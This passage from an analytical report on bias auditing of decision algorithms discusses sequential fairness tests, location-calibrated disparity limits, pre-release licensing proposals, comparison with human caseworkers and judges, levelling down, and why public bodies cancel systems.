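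Fan and Wang then applied both rules to 38 audits of standard datasets. The simple rule recommended repair in 32 and the new method in only eight. The new method moved 20 of the other 24 to data collection and four to monitoring. These results show how often the new method postpones repair, but we can't tell from them whether postponing was right, because nobody knows which systems needed repair.

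The method did worst where serious bias was rare. Its calibrated version incurred losses about 54% higher than the best possible rule in that setting, compared with at most 2% higher in four others, because it delayed its decision while evidence accumulated slowly. Fan and Wang accept that an organisation may need a precautionary policy where waiting would do too much harm.

### Testing until the answer is clear

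An outside auditor who can only send requests to a system may want to stop testing as soon as the answer is clear. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) designed a test for this in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*. The auditor sets a disparity limit and sends one case at a time. After each answer, the auditor compares how well the data fit two explanations, the best-fitting one in which the disparity exceeds the limit and the best-fitting one in which it does not. The auditor stops with a verdict of "over the limit" when the data fit the first explanation 16 times as well as the second, or "within the limit" when they fit the second about 4.7 times as well as the first. If neither happens within 4,000 cases, or before the cases run out, there is no verdict.

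Pitsiorlas and colleagues tried the method on models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They set a limit of 5 percentage points on the gap between men and women, and ran each audit 20 times, each time with the cases in a different order. The table shows the results for one model from each of two datasets.

| Dataset and measure | True gap | Over the limit | Within the limit | No verdict | Average cases used |
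| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult, selection rate | 17.2 points | 100% | 0% | 0% | 191 |
| California survey, selection rate | 9.2 points | 75% | 0% | 25% | 2,349 |
| Adult, true positive rate | 7.5 points | 20% | 0% | 80% | 2,751 |
| California survey, true positive rate | 2.0 points | 0% | 70% | 30% | 2,711 |

The test found very large gaps quickly. When the gap was 7.5 points, it was usually still inconclusive after all 3,362 available cases. A conventional test on the same cases gave the correct answer every time, as expected, because Pitsiorlas and colleagues had calculated that answer from those cases.

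Wrong verdicts were rare, though the test put one model with a gap of only 0.9 points over the limit in two of its 20 runs. The stopping rule uses numbers from a simpler kind of test and does not guarantee a specific error rate. Using the model's internal scores instead of its yes-or-no answers reduced the average number of cases for the California selection rates from 2,349 to 708, but it did not help with the 7.5-point gap.

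This makes the method useful for a quick first check of a hosted model, especially one that the provider may soon change. It is less useful for borderline systems, where an organisation and its critics are most likely to disagree. A regulator that adopted it would have to decide in advance what to do when it produces no verdict.

### A limit that misleads in another city

Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, argue that a disparity limit calibrated in one population can give the wrong answer in another. They study decisions such as lending, in which a person's address reveals something about race or class. Their measure pairs people whose qualifications are similar once the part explained by location is removed. It then counts the pairs in which the person from the area with more members of the protected group got the worse outcome,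 giving more weight to closely matched pairs and to pairs from very different areas.

Even a fair system scores above zero on this measure, because some of these pairs occur by chance. Its typical score depends on who lives where. Outcomes may also cluster for legitimate reasons, such as local job markets, and in a particular city those clusters may happen to fall where the protected group lives.

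Jafta and colleagues tested the argument on simulated cities of 800 people, some with fair systems and some with unfair ones. They first set a limit of 0.0441, which only 5% of fair systems exceeded in cities without such clustering. They then calculated a separate limit for each city by fitting a model of fair decisions to the city's data, using it to generate 499 new sets of outcomes, and taking the score that only 5% of those sets exceeded. The table shows two of the cities.

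| | City A | City B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system is really | Fair | Unfair |
| Average score of a fair system there | 0.0455 | 0.0363 |
| Measured score | 0.0468 | 0.0405 |
| Verdict with the carried-over limit of 0.0441 | Flagged | Cleared |
| The city's own limit | 0.0508 | 0.0396 |
| Verdict with the city's own limit | Cleared | Flagged |

The carried-over limit is wrong both times. Jafta and colleagues picked these cities as illustrations, but the pattern also appears across the roughly 500 cities of each kind. Where outcomes clustered, the carried-over limit flagged 9.2% of fair systems, while the cities' own limits flagged 3.4%. The cities' own limits also detected fewer unfair systems, 22.4% compared with 27.4%. Because they miss more than three-quarters of unfair systems, they cannot establish that a system is fair, and Jafta and colleagues say that a failure to flag a system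 is weak evidence of fairness.

Some fixed limits are compatible with their argument. If a system has the same false positive rate in two groups, the measured gap between them will average zero in any city, so a regulator could keep one limit and let the confidence interval vary with the sample. The problem returns with measures that pick out the worst result, such as the lowest of several impact ratios, which pymetrics used. Even for a fair system, the lowest ratio will tend to be below 1 by chance, and further below when the groups are small.

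Calibrating each city separately also leaves more to the auditor's judgement, because someone has to decide how much local variation in outcomes is legitimate. In one version of the simulation, allowing for finer variation reduced the share of unfair systems detected from 47% to 15%. Jafta and colleagues want the regulator to make this choice before anyone sees the outcomes. The audit data need similar protection, because *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows that a firm can affect the result by choosing its own data.

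### Who bears the cost of waiting

Before release, much of the cost of waiting falls on the developer, who loses sales and pays for more tests. People whom a better system would have helped also lose something, since they stay with the existing process. But the new system's errors harm nobody during the delay, and the developer can collect data by running it in the background. An equivalence test suits this stage because it requires the developer to supply the evidence, and the developer is best able to get it.

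While auditors wait for more evidence about a system already in use, it continues to harm the people it treats worse. If they waited until the invented fraud model had screened 2,200 people in group B who should not be flagged, it would wrongly flag about 154 of them, 44 more than at group A's rate. In the Illinois data, the extra premiums were $34 to $158 a year. As Huang and Hooker point out, policyholders keep paying them if an audit wrongly clears the insurer.

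For a system already in use, Fan and Wang's recommendation to collect more data leaves open whether the system should keep running in the meantime. If it keeps running, the organisation should reduce the possible harm, for instance with a stricter score cut-off or a second check of every flag.

Tang and colleagues offer tests suited to different decisions. One is for certifying a violation and has a low risk of false accusation. The others are for early warning and produce more false alarms but miss fewer real problems. An organisation could use an early-warning test to trigger temporary restrictions that are easy to reverse, and require the stricter test before permanently withdrawing a system that people rely on.

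Even an early-warning test may come too late if the harm is rare and serious. Suppose a medical system makes a dangerous mistake with 1 in 10,000 patients in one group and 2 in 10,000 in another. To detect that difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level, auditors would need about 235,000 patients from each group. By then, the system would have made the mistake with about 47 patients in the second group.

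## Whether not releasing should be the default

An audit often leaves doubt about how large a disparity is, and even a precise result does not settle whether people should have to accept it. The default determines who has to supply the evidence. If the default is to withhold a system, the developer has to show that release is justified. Otherwise, the people affected have to prove harm, usually without the data they need to do so.

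Some legal scholars want a presumption against release. Other researchers think the fair test is whether a system does better than the people it would replace. Amnesty International wants governments to give up certain uses altogether.

### Approval before release

*An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) proposes a US federal agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. Developers of certain complex and dangerous algorithms would not be allowed to sell them until the agency had found them safe and effective for their intended use, with satisfactory measures against misuse. Tutt's main reason is that people cannot reliably predict how machine-learning systems will fail, and cannot always explain the failures afterwards. When IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show Jeopardy!, it answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities, and its programmers could only guess why. In a 2016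 blog post of the same title, Tutt limits pre-sale trials to especially complex algorithms that could endanger health and safety, such as those in self-driving cars.

Tutt's test is whether a system is safe and effective, so a system could pass it while working better for one group than another. The real FDA already reviews medical AI without limiting how much its performance may differ between groups.

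Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, propose that providers of high-risk AI should have to show that a system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable before selling it. A public authority would decide, and the public could read the justification or a summary of it. In an earlier paper, *From Transparency to Justification*, they call this approach a "presumption of unlawfulness". They would start with the largest companies' most troubling practices, and suggest that some duties could apply once a system affects more than a million people.

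Malgieri and Pasquale argue, in part, that developers have more money than regulators and can treat small fines as a cost of doing business. They also argue that if regulators wait until a system is in use, every option may be harmful. In early 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked the companion chatbot Replika, and later ChatGPT, after many people had come to rely on them, and some users were distressed. They think the bans were justified, but a decision before release would have spared those users that distress.

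AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* warns that approval of this kind could become "check-box certification" and give industry a chance to capture its regulator. A certificate can also mislead. The pymetrics models passed a test before release but often failed with real applicants. The authority would also have to define "non-discriminatory" precisely, because if it required equality on every measure, it would license almost nothing. Only the new system would need a licence, although the caseworkers or judges it would replace may discriminate too.

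### Comparing the system with people

Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues studied bail decisions in New York City. Judges there decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail, and they are supposed to consider whether a defendant would return to court. In the researchers' simulation, published in 2018, a model could have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing missed court dates. It could have achieved gains like these while also reducing racial disparities.

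Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if a judge had released them. The researchers got around this by comparing judges who saw similar cases but differed in leniency. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was on record. They then used the model to pick the riskiest of these to jail until the jailing rate matched that of a stricter judge, and compared the results. This is good evidence that the model could rank defendants better than judges did. It doesn't show what would happen in a courtroom, where judges can ignore a score or pursue other aims.

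If a court withheld a model that informs jail decisions because some disparity remained, it could keep people in jail unnecessarily and leave a larger disparity in place. Loek Berkers made a similar complaint when Amsterdam dropped Smart Check and went back to its caseworkers.

In a second paper, Kleinberg and other co-authors argued that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. A judge may not know, or may not admit, why one defendant seemed riskier than another. With an algorithm, an investigator can examine the training data and the outcome it was trained to predict, then change one input and run the case again. But this requires the organisation to keep those records and hand them over.

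### Uses to rule out whatever the audit shows

*Automating Suspicion* (Amnesty International, 2026) argues that governments should ban risk profiling in law enforcement, social security and migration. It defines risk profiling as estimating how likely people are to break a law or rule. The ban would cover simple rule-based systems as well as machine learning, and would apply even if a person made the final decision.

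One of its arguments is that nobody can observe a "risk of fraud", so developers train models to predict substitutes such as past mistakes on benefit claims, many of them innocent. The records also depend on whom officials chose to investigate. If a profile sends investigators mostly to one group, they will find more offences there, and a model trained on the new records will rate that group as even riskier.

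Another argument is that a profile places a person under suspicion because of what similar people did, and this has already happened by the time an official reviews the case. Under human rights law, a government needs very weighty reasons to treat people differently on grounds such as race, and Amnesty International does not accept a higher detection rate as such a reason. Hans de Zwart had a similar objection to Smart Check. He doubted that AI belonged in decisions about such vulnerable people at all. Making error rates equal across groups would not resolve either objection.

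Amnesty's researchers drew on 133 peer-reviewed publications and looked for some more favourable to prediction. They conclude that risk profiling of individuals cannot deliver accurate predictions of crime or benefit fraud. That conclusion goes too far if the question is whether a model can do better than an official. The bail model made many mistakes, but in the simulation it made fewer than the judges. The argument about suspicion is stronger because it doesn't depend on the model's accuracy.

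Amnesty International also distrusts statistical testing as a way to justify a profile. It criticises the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit, which tested three criteria that the national student finance agency had used to look for grant fraud. Algorithm Audit found no statistical support for using age or type of education. The distance between a student's home and the parents' home did have predictive value, but it was so closely linked to migration background that the auditors rejected it too. Amnesty would have rejected all three criteria at the start because the agency had not documented why it chose them. That would have been quicker, but the testing reached the same conclusion and did not make the profile seem more legitimate than it was.

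A ban would not by itself end suspicion based on group membership, because a caseworker can act on a hunch about a type of person without any software. Governments would also have to change the existing process, for instance by investigating only when there is concrete evidence, such as a bank payment missing from a claim. Amnesty International's definition of risk profiling allows for that kind of check.

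### When everyone gains but a disparity appears

A hypothetical example shows where these views differ. A welfare office's caseworkers wrongly investigate 60 of every 1,000 people in each of two groups of equal size. The office tests a model that might replace the caseworkers. The table includes an altered version of this model and a different model.

| Wrongly investigated per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B | Gap |
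| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caseworkers | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| First model | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| First model, altered to remove the gap | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Second model | 20 | 70 | 50 |

The first model halves the total number of wrong investigations. Group B gains less than group A but is still much better off than before. If the standard is whether the model does better than the caseworkers, the office should release it. A licensing authority with a disparity limit of 10 per 1,000 would refuse it, and group B would then suffer 20 more wrong investigations per 1,000 than with the model, even though the limit is meant to protect that group. Amnesty would reject the model regardless of the numbers.

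The office could meet the disparity limit by making the model worse for group A, as in the third row of the table. Group A would then have 20 more wrong investigations per 1,000, and nobody in group B would benefit. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means achieving equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, describe how closing a gap between groups could harm patients in cancer screening. A model misses more future cancers in Black patients than in White ones. Its developers first move the Black patients it is least certain about from "low risk" to "high risk". This catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans, and the developers continue until the loss of accuracy becomes unacceptable. If a gap remains, they can close it by moving some White patients from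 "high risk" to "low risk". Doctors then miss more cancers in White patients without finding any more in Black patients.

Developers can cause this without intending to. The usual procedure searches for the most accurate model that satisfies the equality condition. Changing a model's least confident answers reduces accuracy only slightly, so the procedure changes such answers in both groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran sample code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found that the better-off group did worse in each of their examples. One of these used reweighting, the method Amsterdam chose. Developers can easily overlook the decline because they tend to report only the gap between groups, not each group's result.

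Mittelstadt and colleagues object to levelling down, in which one group loses and the only result is a smaller gap between groups. A loss for one group is not levelling down if another group gains from it. If a care programme with 100 places offers more of them to sick Black patients, fewer are left for others, but more sick Black patients can get care.

They accept equality measures as a warning that something may be wrong, but think using them to choose which model to deploy is dangerous. They would set a minimum standard for every group, which in the welfare example could be a ceiling of 30 wrong investigations per 1,000. The first model would fail because its rate for group B is 40, and making it worse for group A would not help it pass. The caseworkers would fail by a wider margin. An office that had to choose between the model and the caseworkers would still have good reason to use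 the model while trying to bring group B's rate down.

Withholding the first model would level down, since it would restore equality at 60 wrong investigations per 1,000 when both groups could have had fewer. The best reply is that the disparity may do harm beyond the investigations themselves. If an official system investigates innocent people in group B twice as often as those in group A, neighbours and employers may come to see group B as dishonest, and the next model may learn from the skewed records. These possible harms are good reasons to restrict the model and keep measuring, but they would have to be serious to outweigh 20 fewer wrong investigations per 1,000 in group B.

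### When one group loses

The second model wrongly investigates 10 more people per 1,000 in group B than the caseworkers did. With 1,000 people in each group, the total still falls from 120 to 90, so an office that looked only at totals would release it. The total improves more when the group made worse off is a smaller share of the population. If group A had 9,000 members and group B 1,000, the total would fall from 600 to 250, although group B would still have 10 more wrong investigations. The comparison with the existing process must therefore cover each group separately.

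The office could use the model for group A and leave group B to the caseworkers. Nobody would be worse off, but the office would be using different procedures for people because of their group, which discrimination law would often forbid. A second check of every flag might work better. If it cleared three in ten of the people wrongly flagged in each group, the rates would fall to 14 and 49, both below the caseworkers' 60. But the British inspection of police face searches suggests that the office should not assume such a check would work.

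Even when a model reduces wrong investigations across a group, it can increase them for some people within it. Suppose the first model's 40 wrong investigations in group B include 20 among its 200 single parents and 20 among the other 800 people. If the caseworkers' rate was 60 per 1,000 throughout the group, the model would reduce wrong investigations from 60 to 40 overall but increase them from 12 to 20 among single parents. De Zwart had warned Amsterdam about this kind of result for migrant women.

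### What the error rates leave out

Software costs little to run again, so an office may use it for far more screenings. At the rate in the example, caseworkers who screen 10,000 applicants once a year wrongly investigate 600 of them. The first model has half that error rate, but if the office ran it on the same 10,000 people every quarter, it would cause 300 wrong investigations each time, or 1,200 a year.

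An error also does more damage if people cannot easily challenge it. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) describes benefit systems in Australia and Michigan that wrongly accused thousands of people of being overpaid. The accused had to prove their innocence, and some went bankrupt or became ill. The Australian system ran for nearly four years. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) reports that when an Arkansas algorithm cut disabled people's home care hours, nobody in the state could explain why one recipient's hours had been cut.

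Organisations that give up a system seldom undo its results. In most of the cases Johnson and colleagues studied where a system had been in use, its owner did not reconsider past decisions. Britain's exam boards were an exception in 2020, when they withdrew all the school-leaving grades that an algorithm had assigned. Returning to the earlier process can also be difficult, because the staff may have left. After courts ruled against algorithms that allocated care, officials had to train human assessors in a hurry. An organisation should therefore plan and pay for a way to reverse the change before it releases a system.

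The comparison also fails if nobody has measured the existing process. Without the caseworkers' figure of 60, the model's supporters could assume the caseworkers do terribly, and its opponents could assume they treat everyone fairly.

A presumption against release could help. An authority could refuse permission until the organisation had measured its existing process and shown that no sizeable group would do worse under the new system. The developer would carry the burden of proof, as Malgieri and Pasquale want, but would not have to show perfect equality. US federal agencies must already compare high-impact AI with their existing process, though they judge the result themselves.

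### Why organisations cancel systems

Two studies have collected cases of cancelled systems. Neither can tell us how often a bias audit is the reason.

Redden and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab, a research group, looked for automated systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. They asked experts for examples and searched news reports and official documents, mostly in 2020. They found 61 cases, each with one or more causes. In 16 of them, a government body had given up or banned face recognition.

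| Factor in the decision | Cases out of 61 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 | 51% |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 | 43% |
| Critical media investigation | 24 | 39% |
| Legal action | 19 | 31% |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 | 21% |
| Critical government review | 12 | 20% |
| Political intervention | 8 | 13% |
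| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 | 10% |
| Company stopped offering the system | 3 | 5% |
| Other | 5 | 8% |

The study has no category for bias audits. The 21% is a poor substitute because it includes privacy and does not show whether anyone ran a test. It may also miss the indirect effect of audits. Redden and colleagues call the Gender Shades audit particularly influential in the debate over face recognition. But a city that banned the technology after a campaign might appear in the table under protest or legal action.

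Public bodies cancelled 31 of the 61 systems after putting them into use, nine after a pilot or test, and three during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums that the researchers classed as pre-emptive. These figures seem to support those who want proof before release, though the sample probably overrepresents late cancellations, because few outsiders hear about a system that a public body drops before anyone uses it.

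Johnson and colleagues examined 40 campaigns against algorithms, drawn from three databases of AI incidents, research literature, web searches and conversations with experts. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the systems, and the other 16 were still in use. The researchers chose cases for their variety and the amount of public information about them, so these figures don't show how often campaigns succeed. They also counted a system as abandoned if a single user had dropped it. The predictive policing software PredPol, for example, counts as abandoned, although the company kept selling it to other cities after some had stopped using it.

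Owners chose to end most of the abandoned systems, and relatively few explained why. The researchers call large audits "highly effective" and cite Gender Shades as their main example, but give no count. They list Amazon's résumé tool as a case of bias, although it also failed at its job. Oregon dropped a tool for screening child welfare reports soon after journalists described racial disparities in a similar tool in Pennsylvania. Oregon's decision was closer to a presumption against use than to a judgment based on the tool's own results.

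Missouri shows how early disclosure can help. The state published its plan for an algorithm to decide who qualified for home care before using it. Legal aid groups, researchers and nurses then completed assessments for 1,200 patients and estimated that many would lose care. The state dropped the algorithm before it could take care away from anyone. The test measured cuts in care across all patients, not disparities between groups, but a bias audit could work the same way.

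Court cases were much slower than voluntary decisions. In Idaho, lawyers for disabled people spent about 2,000 hours, plus more than $40,000 on experts, to win a settlement over an algorithm that had cut their clients' care budgets. People with less help would probably have had to live with the cuts, which is a strong argument for placing the burden of proof on the organisation releasing the system.

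### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Besides Amnesty's proposed ban, recent proposals concentrate on what organisations should examine before they buy or build a system. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Policy Agenda for Fostering Trust and Fairness in AI* (2026) calls for procurement rules, public consultation, safeguards for each sector and remedies for people harmed. It also raises the question of whether some technology should be used at all, since software that monitors workers can harm them even when it works as intended. Procurement is a promising stage for a bias test because a public body can refuse to sign a contract until the vendor supplies results for each group, without waiting for a new licensing authority.

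*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes keeping risks as low as reasonably practicable, which would also discourage levelling down. In the welfare example, the proposal would push the developer to keep reducing group B's 40 wrong investigations but give no reason to raise group A's 20.

van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, recommend examining a model's inputs, and the history behind them, before anyone uses it. They argue that Rotterdam could have spotted the bias in its welfare model this way. The inputs included language courses, neighbourhood, household composition and past partners, and Dutch welfare policy had long treated migrant mothers with suspicion. The authors already knew which groups the model scored highly, so their analysis does not show how well the method would predict bias in an untested system.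 But it needs no data on individuals, and a city could do it before paying anyone to build a model.

They also list eight Dutch government systems with known discriminatory features. Seven had gone out of service by 2023, after three to 15 years of use (median seven). The list is partial and leaves out any system that officials rejected before using it.
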